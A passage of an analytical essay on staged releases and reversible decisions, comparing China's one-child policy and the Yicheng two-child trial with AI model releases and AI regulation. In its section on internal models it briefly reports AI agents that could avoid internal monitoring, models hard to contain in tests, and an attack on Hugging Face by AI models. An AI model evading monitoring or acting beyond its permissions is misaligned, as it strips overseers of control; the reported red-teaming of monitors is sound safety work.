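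In the simplest version, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, provided it doesn't kill everyone. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching increases average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 per cent. That limit depends on the large gain in lifespan, and would fall to 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20 years.

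A choice between only launching now and never launching also gives waiting no value. When Bostrom allows for delay, the best length of wait depends on how fast safety improves. A short wait is enough if safety improves very fast, but waiting usually achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime if progress is very slow. The longest waits make sense when the rate is in between. In many of the cases Bostrom considers, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly before full deployment, though a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

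A rough calculation suggests this objection is weaker against a short, productive delay than it first appears. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than it lost if it cut the chance of universal death by one percentage point. The objection is much stronger against a ban with no end date, or against delaying a medical system that could do little harm.

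Bostrom counts only people who already exist. Including future generations would usually strengthen the case for caution, since extinction would also prevent them from ever living. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected on the forum LessWrong that the calculation left out almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that it covers only one ethical perspective, and not necessarily the right one overall. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and fears being killed by AI before the age of 65. This disagreement is partly about the size of the risk, since even someone who cares only about people alive today should want a delay if the danger is high and time would reduce it.

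### Options that people never use

The value of 51 in the worked example assumes that the company will act on what it learns, launching the system after the year is up if it is good and abandoning it if it is bad. Tewari cites a warning from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that a sequence of decisions is not automatically an option. To be one, it needs a limit on the possible loss and a real decision to make later.

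By the time a company receives a warning about a system, it may have promised the system to customers, and its managers' careers may depend on it. Suppose a year's wait exposes half of all harmful systems, but the company abandons only a third of those. It then avoids 17 per cent of the expected harm, below the 19 per cent needed to make waiting worthwhile. In that case, making it easier to abandon a product may do more good than improving the tests.

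A pause can fail in the opposite way if officials keep asking for more evidence and never approve a good system. In the example, deploying now is better than waiting for perfect information if a good system's chance of approval after the wait is below about 24 per cent. A law can also stay in force too long, as China's birth limit did after fertility had fallen well below replacement. A sunset or review clause can force a decision, though not necessarily a good one.

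## Releasing in stages so that delayed harm can show

Waiting alone can't reveal harms that appear only when people use something, but a small release sometimes can. China tried one during the one-child years. The Yicheng trial mentioned earlier allowed rural couples two children in a Shanxi farming county of about 258,000 people. It began in July 1985 and was still running 30 years later, when the national limit rose to two.

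### Two children, late and far apart

The demographer Liang Zhongtang had proposed the trial because villagers were resisting the one-child limit. *Too early or too late* (Qin and Wang, 2017) sets out its strict conditions. Women had to wait until 23 to marry and men until 25, both three years above the legal minimum. A woman could have her first child at 24 and her second at 30. She needed a permit for the second and had to accept sterilisation after it. Urban couples and state employees in the county could still have only one child.

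Local officials feared a surge in births, but the county grew more slowly than the country. In the table, the growth figures to 2000 come from Sixth Tone's *Pioneer of Two-Child Policy Ignored for Three Decades*. The rest come from *完善生育政策的曙光* (2000) by Zhang Chunyuan, a Peking University demographer who wanted other rural areas to adopt the policy.

| Measure | Yicheng | Shanxi | China |
|---|---|---|---|
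| Population growth, 1982 to 1990 | 8.4% | 13.7% | 12.5% |
| Population growth, 1982 to 2000 | 20.7% | 28.4% | 25.5% |
| Boys per 100 girls under age one, 1990 census | 106.4 | 109.2 | 111.8 |

The county's sex ratio at birth stayed normal while the national ratio rose. County records list 15,850 boys and 15,048 girls born from 1991 to 1998, or 105.3 boys per 100 girls. With that many births, chance could move the figure by only about 2 per cent either way, so the true ratio was probably between 103 and 108. *Rural 2-child policy gives birth to new possibilities* (Duan and Shan, 2011) reports that the county's family planning bureau was giving a ratio of 104 in 2011, when the latest census had found about 118 for the whole country. It also reports that about one eligible household in eight had given up its right to a second child.

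The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese county reins in birth-rate* reports that results like these led the trial's designers to conclude that the one-child policy may never have been necessary.

### Why Yicheng was not a clean test

The slow growth is weak evidence, because Yicheng's birth rate was already low, as Goodkind pointed out. In 1972 the county had 19.0 births per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 29.7 in the other Shanxi counties that Qin and Wang examined. In 1984, the last year before the trial, the figures were 11.0 and 14.4. A county that started with a lower birth rate would probably have grown more slowly under either policy.

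Officials also chose the county for qualities that made success likely. Liang said they picked it because it was mostly rural, it had a railway, which made supervision easier, and local people welcomed the idea. Shi Renbing (2008), in *对“二孩政策”生育控制作用机制的思考*, adds that it had strong leaders and a good record in birth planning. Shi compares what followed to the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know they are being watched. A former head of the county's birth-planning commission said officials had to work harder because the trial was supposed to be a model for the whole country.

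The county could also lose its privilege, because higher officials set it population targets as tight as those elsewhere and could cancel the trial if it missed them. Cadres and villagers therefore both had a reason to make the trial succeed. Shi favours neither policy, but warns that these effects would disappear once every county had the same rule.

Yicheng's results are also hard to interpret because the county tested several changes at once. Later marriage and a six-year gap between births lower the number of births each year even if every couple ends up with two children. In 1989 women in Yicheng had their second child at 27.4 on average, compared with 25.8 in Shanxi as a whole. Shi suggests that the delay also gave couples time to decide against a second child as raising a child became more expensive. The national two-child policy of 2016 required neither late marriage nor spacing,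 so Yicheng could not show what that policy would do.

Qin and Wang tried to make a better comparison by building a synthetic county, like the "synthetic China" described earlier. They made it from 114 other counties and districts in Shanxi and matched it to Yicheng's birth rate from 1972 to 1984. The two birth rates did not clearly differ up to 1990, but Yicheng had 2.35 more births per 1,000 people than the synthetic county in 2000 and 1.97 more in 2010. When they repeated the comparison with each of the other counties in Yicheng's place, more than 90 per cent of them showed a smaller gap in those two years.

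The early result may only mean that the two policies differed little in practice. Over the trial's first ten years, most Yicheng couples who had a second child did so without a permit, having married too young or not waited long enough for the second birth. Elsewhere in Shanxi, many officials and villagers mistakenly thought the national relaxation of 1984 allowed everyone to have two children.

The later result has a different weakness. Because Yicheng's birth rate was so low, the synthetic county that best matched it was made up largely of urban districts, including one in the provincial capital. Only 56 per cent of the synthetic county's people were agricultural, compared with 93 per cent of Yicheng's. City people tend to have fewer children anyway, so Qin and Wang think they may have overestimated the effect of the two-child rule.

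They call an effect of two births per 1,000 people very limited, and it is small compared with the 18 per 1,000 implied by one forecast for the whole country. But Yicheng recorded only about 14 births per 1,000 people in 1998, so the policy would account for about one birth in seven, which adds up over a generation.

Their study doesn't cover the sex ratio. Riley (2017), in *The Experiment of Eight Million People*, reports surveys that compared Yicheng with Quwo, a similar county where most couples could have a second child only if the first was a girl. People in Yicheng held slightly more traditional views about needing a son, yet the county's sex ratio was lower. This is the best evidence that Yicheng's rule helped. But Yicheng already had a normal ratio in 1981, when none of the other counties in its prefecture did.

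Three other areas ran long two-child trials, with mixed results that Yicheng alone would not have shown. Enshi had a normal ratio of boys to girls throughout. Jiuquan had 108 boys per 100 girls in 2000, compared with 119 in its province. But in Chengde the ratio stayed above 115 from 1999 to 2004, slightly higher than in the surrounding province, and researchers traced most of the excess to its poorest and most mountainous parts.

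Many scholars have used Yicheng to argue that birth limits mattered less to China's fall in fertility than people commonly think. Wei and Zhang went back to the documents to examine that argument in *Re-examination of the Yicheng Two-Child Program* (2014). Qin and Wang, who rely on Wei and Zhang's account of the trial's rules, count them among the researchers who found that allowing two children did little to raise fertility. But the trial can't show what would have happened without limits, because Yicheng replaced one set of compulsory rules with another. An official there told Marketplace, in *China more kids or more stuff* (2010), that in one year her office had to "convince" five women to undergo sterilisation.

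### Four requirements for a useful stage

Yicheng's strengths and weaknesses suggest what a stage needs if it is to reveal delayed harm:

1. It lasts longer than the harm takes to appear, or the people in charge can measure something earlier that reliably predicts the harm.
2. It has a comparison group that differs only in not having the new rule or product.
3. It covers enough people to separate a real effect from chance.
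4. Someone has to act on the result, and has said beforehand which result would lead to which action.

The Yicheng trial ran long enough and, for measuring the sex ratio, covered enough people, but its comparison groups were weak. Officials could cancel the trial if it failed, but nobody had to extend it if it succeeded.

An early measure matters most when harm takes a long time to appear. A shortage of brides takes more than 20 years to appear, but the skewed sex ratio at birth that causes it can be measured in the year the children are born. This ratio is an unusually good early measure because almost every child survives to marrying age, so the later shortage can be calculated from it with simple arithmetic.

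Size determines how quickly that warning becomes clear. Suppose an official wants to know whether the ratio has risen above the natural 105. The official accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise. The number of births needed is roughly

7.85 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the natural share of boys, 0.512, and d is the rise in that share. The 7.85 comes from the two chosen percentages. At a ratio of 110 the share of boys is 0.524, so d is only 0.0116 and the test needs about 14,500 births. Yicheng recorded about 3,900 births a year in the 1990s.

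| Ratio the official wants to tell from 105 | Births needed | Time in a county like Yicheng |
|---|---|---|
| 107 | 88,000 | 23 years |
| 110 | 14,500 | nearly 4 years |
| 115 | 3,800 | 1 year |
| 120 | 1,800 | under 6 months |

So data from a single county could have revealed a moderate distortion about 16 years before the first shortage of brides. One year's data would have revealed little, though, because with 3,900 births a normal ratio of 105 can come out anywhere between 99 and 112 by chance, and Yicheng's yearly ratio did range from 100.4 to 109.6.

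These numbers apply to an official who already knows the natural ratio. An official who has to compare two counties instead needs about 29,000 births in each, which takes more than seven years. Running the same test after each of four years, and stopping at the first alarm, also raises the risk of a false alarm from 5 per cent to about 13 per cent.

Officials can detect harm sooner if they monitor the group in which it is most likely to appear. In the earlier example of 1,000 couples who could have a second child only after a girl, sex selection raised the overall ratio to 112.6 and the ratio among second births to 130. Detecting the overall rise takes about 6,400 births. Detecting the rise among second births takes about 700 second births, or some 2,100 births in all. An official who had asked beforehand who would want to select a baby's sex could therefore have detected the change in about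 a third of the time.

### The requirements applied to AI

Effects on schoolchildren suit this kind of trial better than most effects of AI, because schools can test pupils with and without the tool. Suppose a city wants to detect a change of 0.1 standard deviations in what pupils can do unaided. If it could randomly assign individual pupils to use the tool, it would need about 1,600 in each group. But whole classes usually get the same tool, and classmates' scores are similar because they share a teacher. If a fifth of the variation in scores lies between classes of 25, the city needs about 9,100 pupils in each group, or about 365 classes.

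A large city has that many classes, and it can test the pupils every year instead of waiting for them to enter the workforce. Yearly tests predict adult outcomes less reliably than the sex ratio at birth does, since a pupil who falls behind at 12 may catch up by 18. They would still reveal a problem many years before national skills figures would.

A ban needs to be tested in the same way. Los Angeles's moratorium covers every pupil, so the district has no comparison group of its own and can't easily learn whether the ban helps. Exempting some schools by lottery would create one at little cost. The district would also have to decide in advance what difference in scores would lead it to end or extend the ban.

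Effects on institutions are harder to measure early. A ministry that lets AI handle benefit claims could record how often its officials overrule the system, and switch it off for a day each month to see whether staff can still do the work. If officials stop overruling the system, they may have lost the ability to notice mistakes, or it may have stopped making them. The ministry could find out which by adding a few deliberately wrong decisions to test cases. To measure effects on beliefs, a developer could randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot and compare the range of their opinions months later. None of these measures has a proven link to harm decades later.

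A small stage can show that a disaster is not common, but it can miss a rare one that could happen regularly after a wide release. If 1,000 people use a system and nothing serious goes wrong, the true rate of serious incidents could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Among 100 million users, that would mean about 300,000 incidents.

### From GPT-2 to Fable and Mythos

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. In February it published a small version but, citing the risk of fake news and spam, held back the largest, which had about 1.5 billion parameters. It published two intermediate versions in May and August, then the full model in November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

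Each stage released a larger model but did not widen access, since anyone could download every version. OpenAI could learn from a small model before publishing a larger one, but it could not withdraw a model once published. Nine months was also a short time in which to find misuse, particularly while the most capable version was unavailable. In August, two graduate students published their own copy of the full-size model, so OpenAI had less to gain by waiting longer.

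In 2026 Anthropic staged its releases by controlling who could use each model. In April it said that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

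In November Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

The restricted stage in April suited the harm that worried Anthropic, because a model can find a flaw in a program within hours and its user can check within days whether the flaw is real. Outside analysts also had time to assess the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

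Two months is far too short for slower effects to appear. The table gives the chance that a harm appears within the two months from April to June, or the seven from April to November, under the earlier assumption that it is equally likely to appear at any time.

| Average time for the harm to appear | Chance within 2 months | Chance within 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 86% | over 99% |
| 1 year | 15% | 44% |
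| 5 years | 3% | 11% |
| 20 years | 1% | 3% |

Even the last row is too optimistic about detecting effects on skills. A shortage of experienced staff takes a decade or more to appear, so the chance of seeing it in the first seven months is zero. The same is true when an agency gradually loses the staff who could replace its AI system. Changes in belief might begin within months, but without a comparison group, a developer could hardly separate them from the effects of everything else that changed people's minds in 2026.

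The April stage also had some of Yicheng's problems. Anthropic chose organisations that it trusted, so it could learn little from their behaviour about what criminals would try. The later public product, Fable 5, was also different because it combined a new model with safeguards for a general audience. Strangers could test those safeguards in earnest only after the June release.

The November split allows a better comparison, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model. If more organisations qualify for Mythos than Anthropic wants to admit at once, it could admit them in random order. Comparing those admitted early with those still using Fable would show how much useful work the safeguards prevent and whether access to Mythos leads to faster fixes. The comparison would not show what happens when malicious users get Mythos, and nobody should run a trial to test that.

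### Rivals, chosen partners and unfixed flaws

Developers often object that rivals will catch up while they wait. The GPT-2 copy shows that this can happen within months. But a short stage need not use up the whole lead. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, a two-month stage used up less than a third of its lead. The objection does rule out a 20-year stage, because no developer could hold a capability back for that long on its own. For slow effects, it is more practical to release the system more widely while a randomly chosen group waits or uses an older version, and to keep measuring both groups for years. This gives up some protection, and it makes sense only for systems that people can later withdraw or change.

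Critics can also point out that a restricted release gives its chosen partners an advantage. A large company with early access can repair its products, and perhaps learn to use the model well, before a small competitor gets access. Early access can also distort the results of the release. Zhang writes that couples in Yicheng felt more satisfied when they compared their rules with those of neighbouring counties, which made them more willing to comply. Chosen partners may likewise report fewer problems if they fear losing access.

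A developer can make early access fairer by publishing its criteria for choosing partners, restricting them to defensive work and setting an end date. It can also choose partners by how many people depend on their software. The volunteers who maintain a widely used program may need early access more than a bank does. Partners will still have some advantage, but a general release on the first day would give attackers access as early as defenders.

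Slow repairs are a more serious problem. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. When the security firm VulnCheck reviewed it, 217 flaws were marked as fixed and another 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). If those fixes took the seven months from April to November, fixing the rest at the same pace would take about 13 years. The true backlog is probably smaller, since many reports are recent and maintainers may fix flaws without updating the ledger, but they clearly can't fix flaws as fast as AI finds them.

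Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November and that attackers exploit a steady share of about 1.4 per cent. If that share has not changed while the total has more than doubled, the number of exploited flaws has also more than doubled.

A stage that ends when partners have found the flaws can therefore end too early. It would be better to end it when fixes for the most dangerous flaws have reached most users. A rival could catch up before then, in which case extra money for maintainers may protect more people than an extra month of restricted access. Developers could also limit how fast they report minor flaws, so that maintainers deal with the dangerous ones first.

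### Models that stay inside the company

A staged release is usually taken to begin with the first outside users, but employees and automated systems inside the company have already used the model by then. A model can harm outsiders before any of them use it, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models showed.

Companies may also keep their strongest models internal for a long time. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones that have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff want to restrict future models to internal use. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

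Internal use has some advantages as a stage, since the company can record everything a model does and switch it off at once. Those advantages depend on complete records. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, describes a three-week test of how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error during training. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

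The four requirements apply here too, with one change. The company's staff both run the stage and benefit from a good result, much as Yicheng's officials did. Someone outside the company therefore needs enough access to check the results, and the first check has to come before the model starts work there.

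## Keeping the power to change course

A trial is little use if nobody with power has to act on it. Chinese officials had working two-child trials from 1985, and national fertility fell below replacement in the early 1990s, yet the leadership kept the one-child limit until the end of 2015. How it made the decision helps explain why changing course took so long.

### A projection of four billion people

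The best-known advocate of a one-child limit for everyone was Song Jian, a missile scientist who had studied the control of machine systems in the Soviet Union. His team used some of China's first computer models to project the population a century ahead. The most alarming projection reached 4.26 billion by 2080 (Yi, Taipei Times).

That case assumed that women would go on having three children each for a hundred years. But Chinese fertility was already below that level and falling. Thornton reports in *Why Xi’s Pro-Natalist Turn is Failing* that it had roughly halved since 1970, to 2.8 by 1977.

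The result depends heavily on that choice. In the 1982 projection described earlier, the population reaches 2.9 billion by 2082 if fertility stays at roughly 2.7 births per woman, but only 1.6 billion at replacement. The projection of more than 4 billion comes from a different model, so the comparison is rough, but the fertility rates behind it and the 1.6 billion figure differ by less than one child per woman.

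Song's team also worked backwards from a target. They estimated that China's ideal population in a hundred years would be 700 million or less, then calculated that reaching it would require a limit close to one child per couple. The target rested on guesses about farming, natural resources and income in 2080, which nobody could check in 1980.

Few people were in a position to object. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) cites the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh's explanation that Mao's government had nearly destroyed sociology and demography, while defence scientists had kept working. At a conference in Chengdu in December 1979, Liang Zhongtang, who later designed the Yicheng trial, argued for two children per couple, born late and far apart. He warned that one-child families would leave young couples supporting four parents and a child. But Liang was a provincial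 official who, as Riley notes, had done his projections by hand, while Song had computer graphs and friends in high office.

Historians disagree about how much Song's projections mattered. Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) argues that he persuaded China's leaders that his solution was the only way out. Her *Just One Child* goes further and describes aerospace engineers taking over population policy. But *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* points out that leaders were already considering a one-child limit in 1978, before they had seen the projections, because they wanted income per person to grow faster. Goodkind compares Song's team to expert witnesses for a government that had already made up its mind.

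The dates favour Goodkind's view. If it is right, publishing the assumptions might not have stopped the policy, but doing so would still have given opponents such as Liang something specific to attack, and a reason to reopen the question when fertility did not stay at three children per woman.

### Why the limit lasted 35 years

The leadership presented the limit as temporary. The open letter of September 1980 said that in about 30 years, once population growth had eased, China could adopt a different policy. But this promise was not binding, and the letter set no expiry date and gave nobody the job of reviewing the limit. *China's One Child Policy at 30* (Wang and Cai, 2010) reports that the limit still applied to nearly two-thirds of couples on its thirtieth anniversary. By then the economist Tian Xueyuan, who had worked on the projections with Song, was calling for change and asking for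 "delivery of the promise in 1980".

Brookings' *Population, Policy, and Politics* treats it as a puzzle that the limit lasted longer than its creators expected. It lasted partly because many people's jobs depended on it. Thornton reports that by 2005 the birth-planning system had more than 500,000 staff in 82,350 offices, helped by another 1.2 million village and neighbourhood officials. Local governments collected the fines.

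The system also made the data needed to judge it less reliable. Officials who missed their birth targets could lose promotion, so many hid births. When the 2000 census found only 1.22 births per woman, the leadership dismissed the figure as an undercount, and officials revised it to 1.8. Some correction was reasonable because parents and officials had hidden children, but the commission that ran the policy had a strong interest in a large one. Its spokesman said in 2007 that a rate of 1.2 would make birth limits unnecessary, according to Yi in Taipei Times.

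Leaders had come close to changing course in 1988. That spring Peng Peiyun, the head of the commission, presented the State Council with the results of the two-child trials. The council had to choose between allowing all rural couples two children and allowing a second child only if the first was a girl. Riley finds that it chose the second option as the more gradual one, because a very large generation was reaching childbearing age and officials feared that couples allowed two children would have three. Some of the experts behind the original limit also resisted a wider change. The commission then cut the number of approved two-child counties from 45 to 13.

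The trials were less than three years old at that point, so some caution was justified. But closing most of them was a mistake, because the leadership would have learned far more by continuing them in 45 counties than in 13.

In April 2004, a group of demographers tried again with a proposal, signed by 16 of them, to gradually allow everyone two children. Officials vetoed their plan to start trials in new areas and disputed their view of how low fertility was. A second appeal in January 2009 also failed.

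Yi considers even the 2004 proposal too timid, because it assumed 1.6 births per woman and warned that an immediate two-child limit would push the population past 1.6 billion. Yi's own prediction of a peak below 1.4 billion was nearly right, and the authorities banned the book that contained it. But Yi also expected 1.47 births per woman in 2023, almost 50% more than the actual figure of about 1.0. Even a critic who was much closer to the truth than the government made an error this large, which is a good reason to schedule reviews instead of relying on a better forecaster.

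The 2010 census finally convinced the leadership to change the policy. It confirmed low fertility and rapid ageing, and by one reading it showed that the number of missing girls had risen from 8.5 million in 2000 to more than 20 million. The government still took five more years to allow all couples a second child.

In 2013 the government merged the birth-planning commission with the health ministry, and by 2015 the national economic planning agency had taken over part of population policy. The leadership also sent reporters from Xinhua, the state news agency, to investigate places with looser rules, and they found good results. Riley sees the old commission's control over the evidence as a main cause of the earlier failures. But very few couples had used the 2013 relaxation, which also calmed fears of a surge in births, so we can't tell from this one case how much the loss of that control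 mattered.

India reversed a coercive birth-control programme much faster. Indira Gandhi's government imposed it in 1975, voters removed her two years later, and her successors quickly abolished it. The election let people who did not run the policy judge it, but it could not restore the fertility of those whom officials had sterilised.

### Writing an exit into the decision

This history suggests four safeguards for an early decision, and each of them is much easier to set up at the start than later.

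People who base a policy on a forecast should publish its assumptions, show how the result changes when the most important one does, and name in advance an observation that would end the policy. China's leaders could have announced in 1980 that the one-child limit would lapse once fertility had been below 2.1 for three years. The limit would then have ended around 1995, about twenty years before it did. Gilman points out in *The Future Has No Data* that a population forecast for 2100 depends on an assumption about future births that no data can settle. Readers therefore need to know who chose the assumption and why.

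A decision should also expire on a set date unless someone renews it. A review clause is weaker, because the old rule continues if the reviewers do nothing or can't agree. Suppose three bodies must all consent before a law can change, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of recognising that the law has outlived its purpose. The chance of repeal after a review is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. With an expiry date, the law survives only if all three wrongly vote to renew it, which has a chance of 0.3³, or about 3 per cent.

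Expiry dates endanger good laws when several bodies must agree to renew them. If three bodies each have an independent 70 per cent chance of recognising that a law is still needed, it has only a 34 per cent chance of renewal. An expiry date therefore suits a rule that would do more damage by lasting too long than by ending too soon. Where a lapse could allow something irreversible, such as the publication of a dangerous model's weights, it is safer to let one body renew the rule alone, or to extend it for a few months while legislators vote.

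*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends periodic review as the default for new technologies, because regulators begin with little information and the technology keeps changing. It treats extreme risks separately, advising regulators to specify the worst outcomes in advance. That advice also applies to expiry dates, because a legislature can't choose a sensible default without knowing what a lapse might allow.

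If China's birth limit had been set to expire in 1990, leaders would almost certainly have renewed it, because they were tightening it at the time. An expiry date therefore needs to be paired with a review by a body that doesn't run the policy. That body needs its own data, because otherwise it will see only what the enforcers choose to count.

Finally, decision-makers should keep the technical means to reverse a decision. In 1983 Chinese medical staff carried out 20.7 million sterilisations and inserted 17.8 million intrauterine devices, according to *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*. Officials forced many women to accept one or the other, and both were abuses. The two methods had the same effect on births that year, but sterilisation is usually permanent, while a doctor could remove a device if the rule changed and a woman wanted another child.

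### How AI rules and promises compare

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and relies on reviews to prompt changes. The European Commission must consider each year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses, and it must evaluate the whole law by August 2029. It can change the high-risk list itself, but lifting a ban requires a new law. Its powers to update parts of the Act last five years and then renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Commission also enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so it partly reviews its own work.

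The EU has nevertheless changed course quickly. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards were not ready. In 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. Rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

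Legislators can evidently loosen a restriction within months, at least when it has not yet taken effect and industry wants the change. But the delay will have effects after it ends. If the evaluation stays in August 2029, the Commission will have 20 months of experience with the first group of rules instead of 36, and 12 months instead of 24 with the product rules. Also, until their makers significantly change the design, the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market, so sixteen more months of sales will add to the number of exempt systems, which may stay in use for years.

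President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

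Firm dates are better than the open letter's "about 30 years", because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient if their clients can replace them, much as Chinese officials had a reason to report low births. The audits would be a stronger safeguard if auditors could publish their findings and companies had to explain publicly why they had dismissed an auditor.

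Anthropic has taken a step to keep reversal technically possible. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models it uses heavily in-house from then on. Keeping old weights is part of the precaution described earlier against harmful traits that pass from one model to the next. Researchers could also test a series of old models to find out when such a trait appeared.

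Reversing a decision takes more than stored weights. A hospital that wanted a retired model back would also need Anthropic to run it, and the hospital's software might no longer work with it. Anthropic's promise to keep the weights doesn't cover training data, which developers would need to retrain from an earlier point. The promise would also end with the company, unless Anthropic deposited copies with an institution likely to outlive it. A thief could steal a dangerous model from storage, so each extra copy adds some risk.

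An archive of old models can't help once a new model's weights are public, because keeping the old model doesn't recall the new one. It also can't help an agency that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work. To reverse course, that agency needs people who still know how to decide a case without AI.

### Whether AI alarm repeats the overpopulation scare

Some writers draw a simpler lesson from the one-child policy, that people should distrust predictions of catastrophe. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted mass famine. World population has since more than doubled, and the famines he predicted never came. The essay blames fears of overpopulation for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child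 policy in China. It warns that slowing AI would also lead to deaths, because AI could help discover new drugs.

The historical claim is partly right. Song's team borrowed from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome that warned of global collapse. Greenhalgh's *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (2003) traces the policy's core ideas to Western science. But China's leaders also had their own economic goals, and officials were already forcing women to have abortions in the 1970s.

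The inference from Ehrlich to AI is weaker. Governments also acted partly on a forecast when they restricted the gases that damage the ozone layer, and few people now regard that as a panic. Pessimists Archive also argues that computers excel at chess because it is a bounded game, so their success there is a poor guide to the real world. A reader replied under the essay that messier tasks might just need more research. The reader's view has held up better, since by 2026 AI models could break into real software.

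Supporters of restrictions answer that some forecasts are better than others, and the population cases confirm this. A forecast of how many 30-year-olds China will have in 2050 is good because all of them are already alive. Song's figure for 2080 was poor, and anyone who knew the recent birth rates could have said so at the time.

By that standard, forecasts of an AI catastrophe are not strong. They aren't based on anything like a census, and they depend on how future systems will behave. But predictions that advanced AI will be safe have the same weaknesses, so poor data can't justify confidence on either side. The essay's most useful point is that people who predict doom should say when they would admit to being wrong. A developer who predicts that a release will be harmless should also have to say what would change its mind.

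Supporters of restrictions also argue that a government can lift a ban, but nobody can undo some of the harms that a ban prevents. The table tests this argument with the three questions used earlier for birth limits, assuming that each decision turns out to be a mistake.

| Decision | The rule | The behaviour | The consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning the training of more capable models | A legislature can repeal it in a day, but may take decades to do so | Developers probably resume quickly, because they still want the models | People whom new medicines would have saved are dead, while lost income and knowledge partly recover |
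| Releasing a model that the developer hosts | The developer can withdraw it within hours | Most users switch to another model | Past harm remains, but this model does no more |
| Publishing a model's weights | The developer can take down its own page within hours | People keep using and altering their copies | The copies remain and can go on doing harm |

Behaviour would recover more easily after the ban than it did after the birth limit. Chinese couples did not want many more children once the state allowed them, but AI companies would almost certainly want to train models again. They might move unusually fast if chipmakers had kept improving their chips during the ban.

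The ban has worse consequences than its supporters tend to admit, since the harm to its victims is as permanent as the harm from a release. But the argument does show that the two mistakes leave different choices open. A government can lift a mistaken ban, while nobody can withhold model weights once they have been published. A developer can still withdraw a model it hosts, so the argument supports strict rules for the most dangerous open releases much better than it supports a ban on everything.

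The harm from a mistaken ban depends largely on how long it lasts. Suppose a technology has a 10 per cent chance of doing 100 units of permanent harm, which a ban would prevent. The expected benefit of the ban is 10 units. If the technology is harmless, the ban does 1 unit of harm for every year it stays in force.

If a government has a 50 per cent chance each year of lifting a mistaken ban, the ban lasts two years on average, about as long as India's programme. The expected harm is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the ban is well worth having. If the yearly chance is 3 per cent, the ban lasts about 33 years on average, nearly as long as China's limit, and the expected harm rises to 30, three times the benefit.

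An easy exit also makes it more likely that a government will lift a ban it needs. But even if that happened a third of the time, and the whole benefit were then lost, the expected benefit would be 6.7, still well above 1.8. On these numbers, people who most want to restrict AI should be the first to ask for an expiry date and an outside reviewer, because the restriction may not be worth having without these safeguards.
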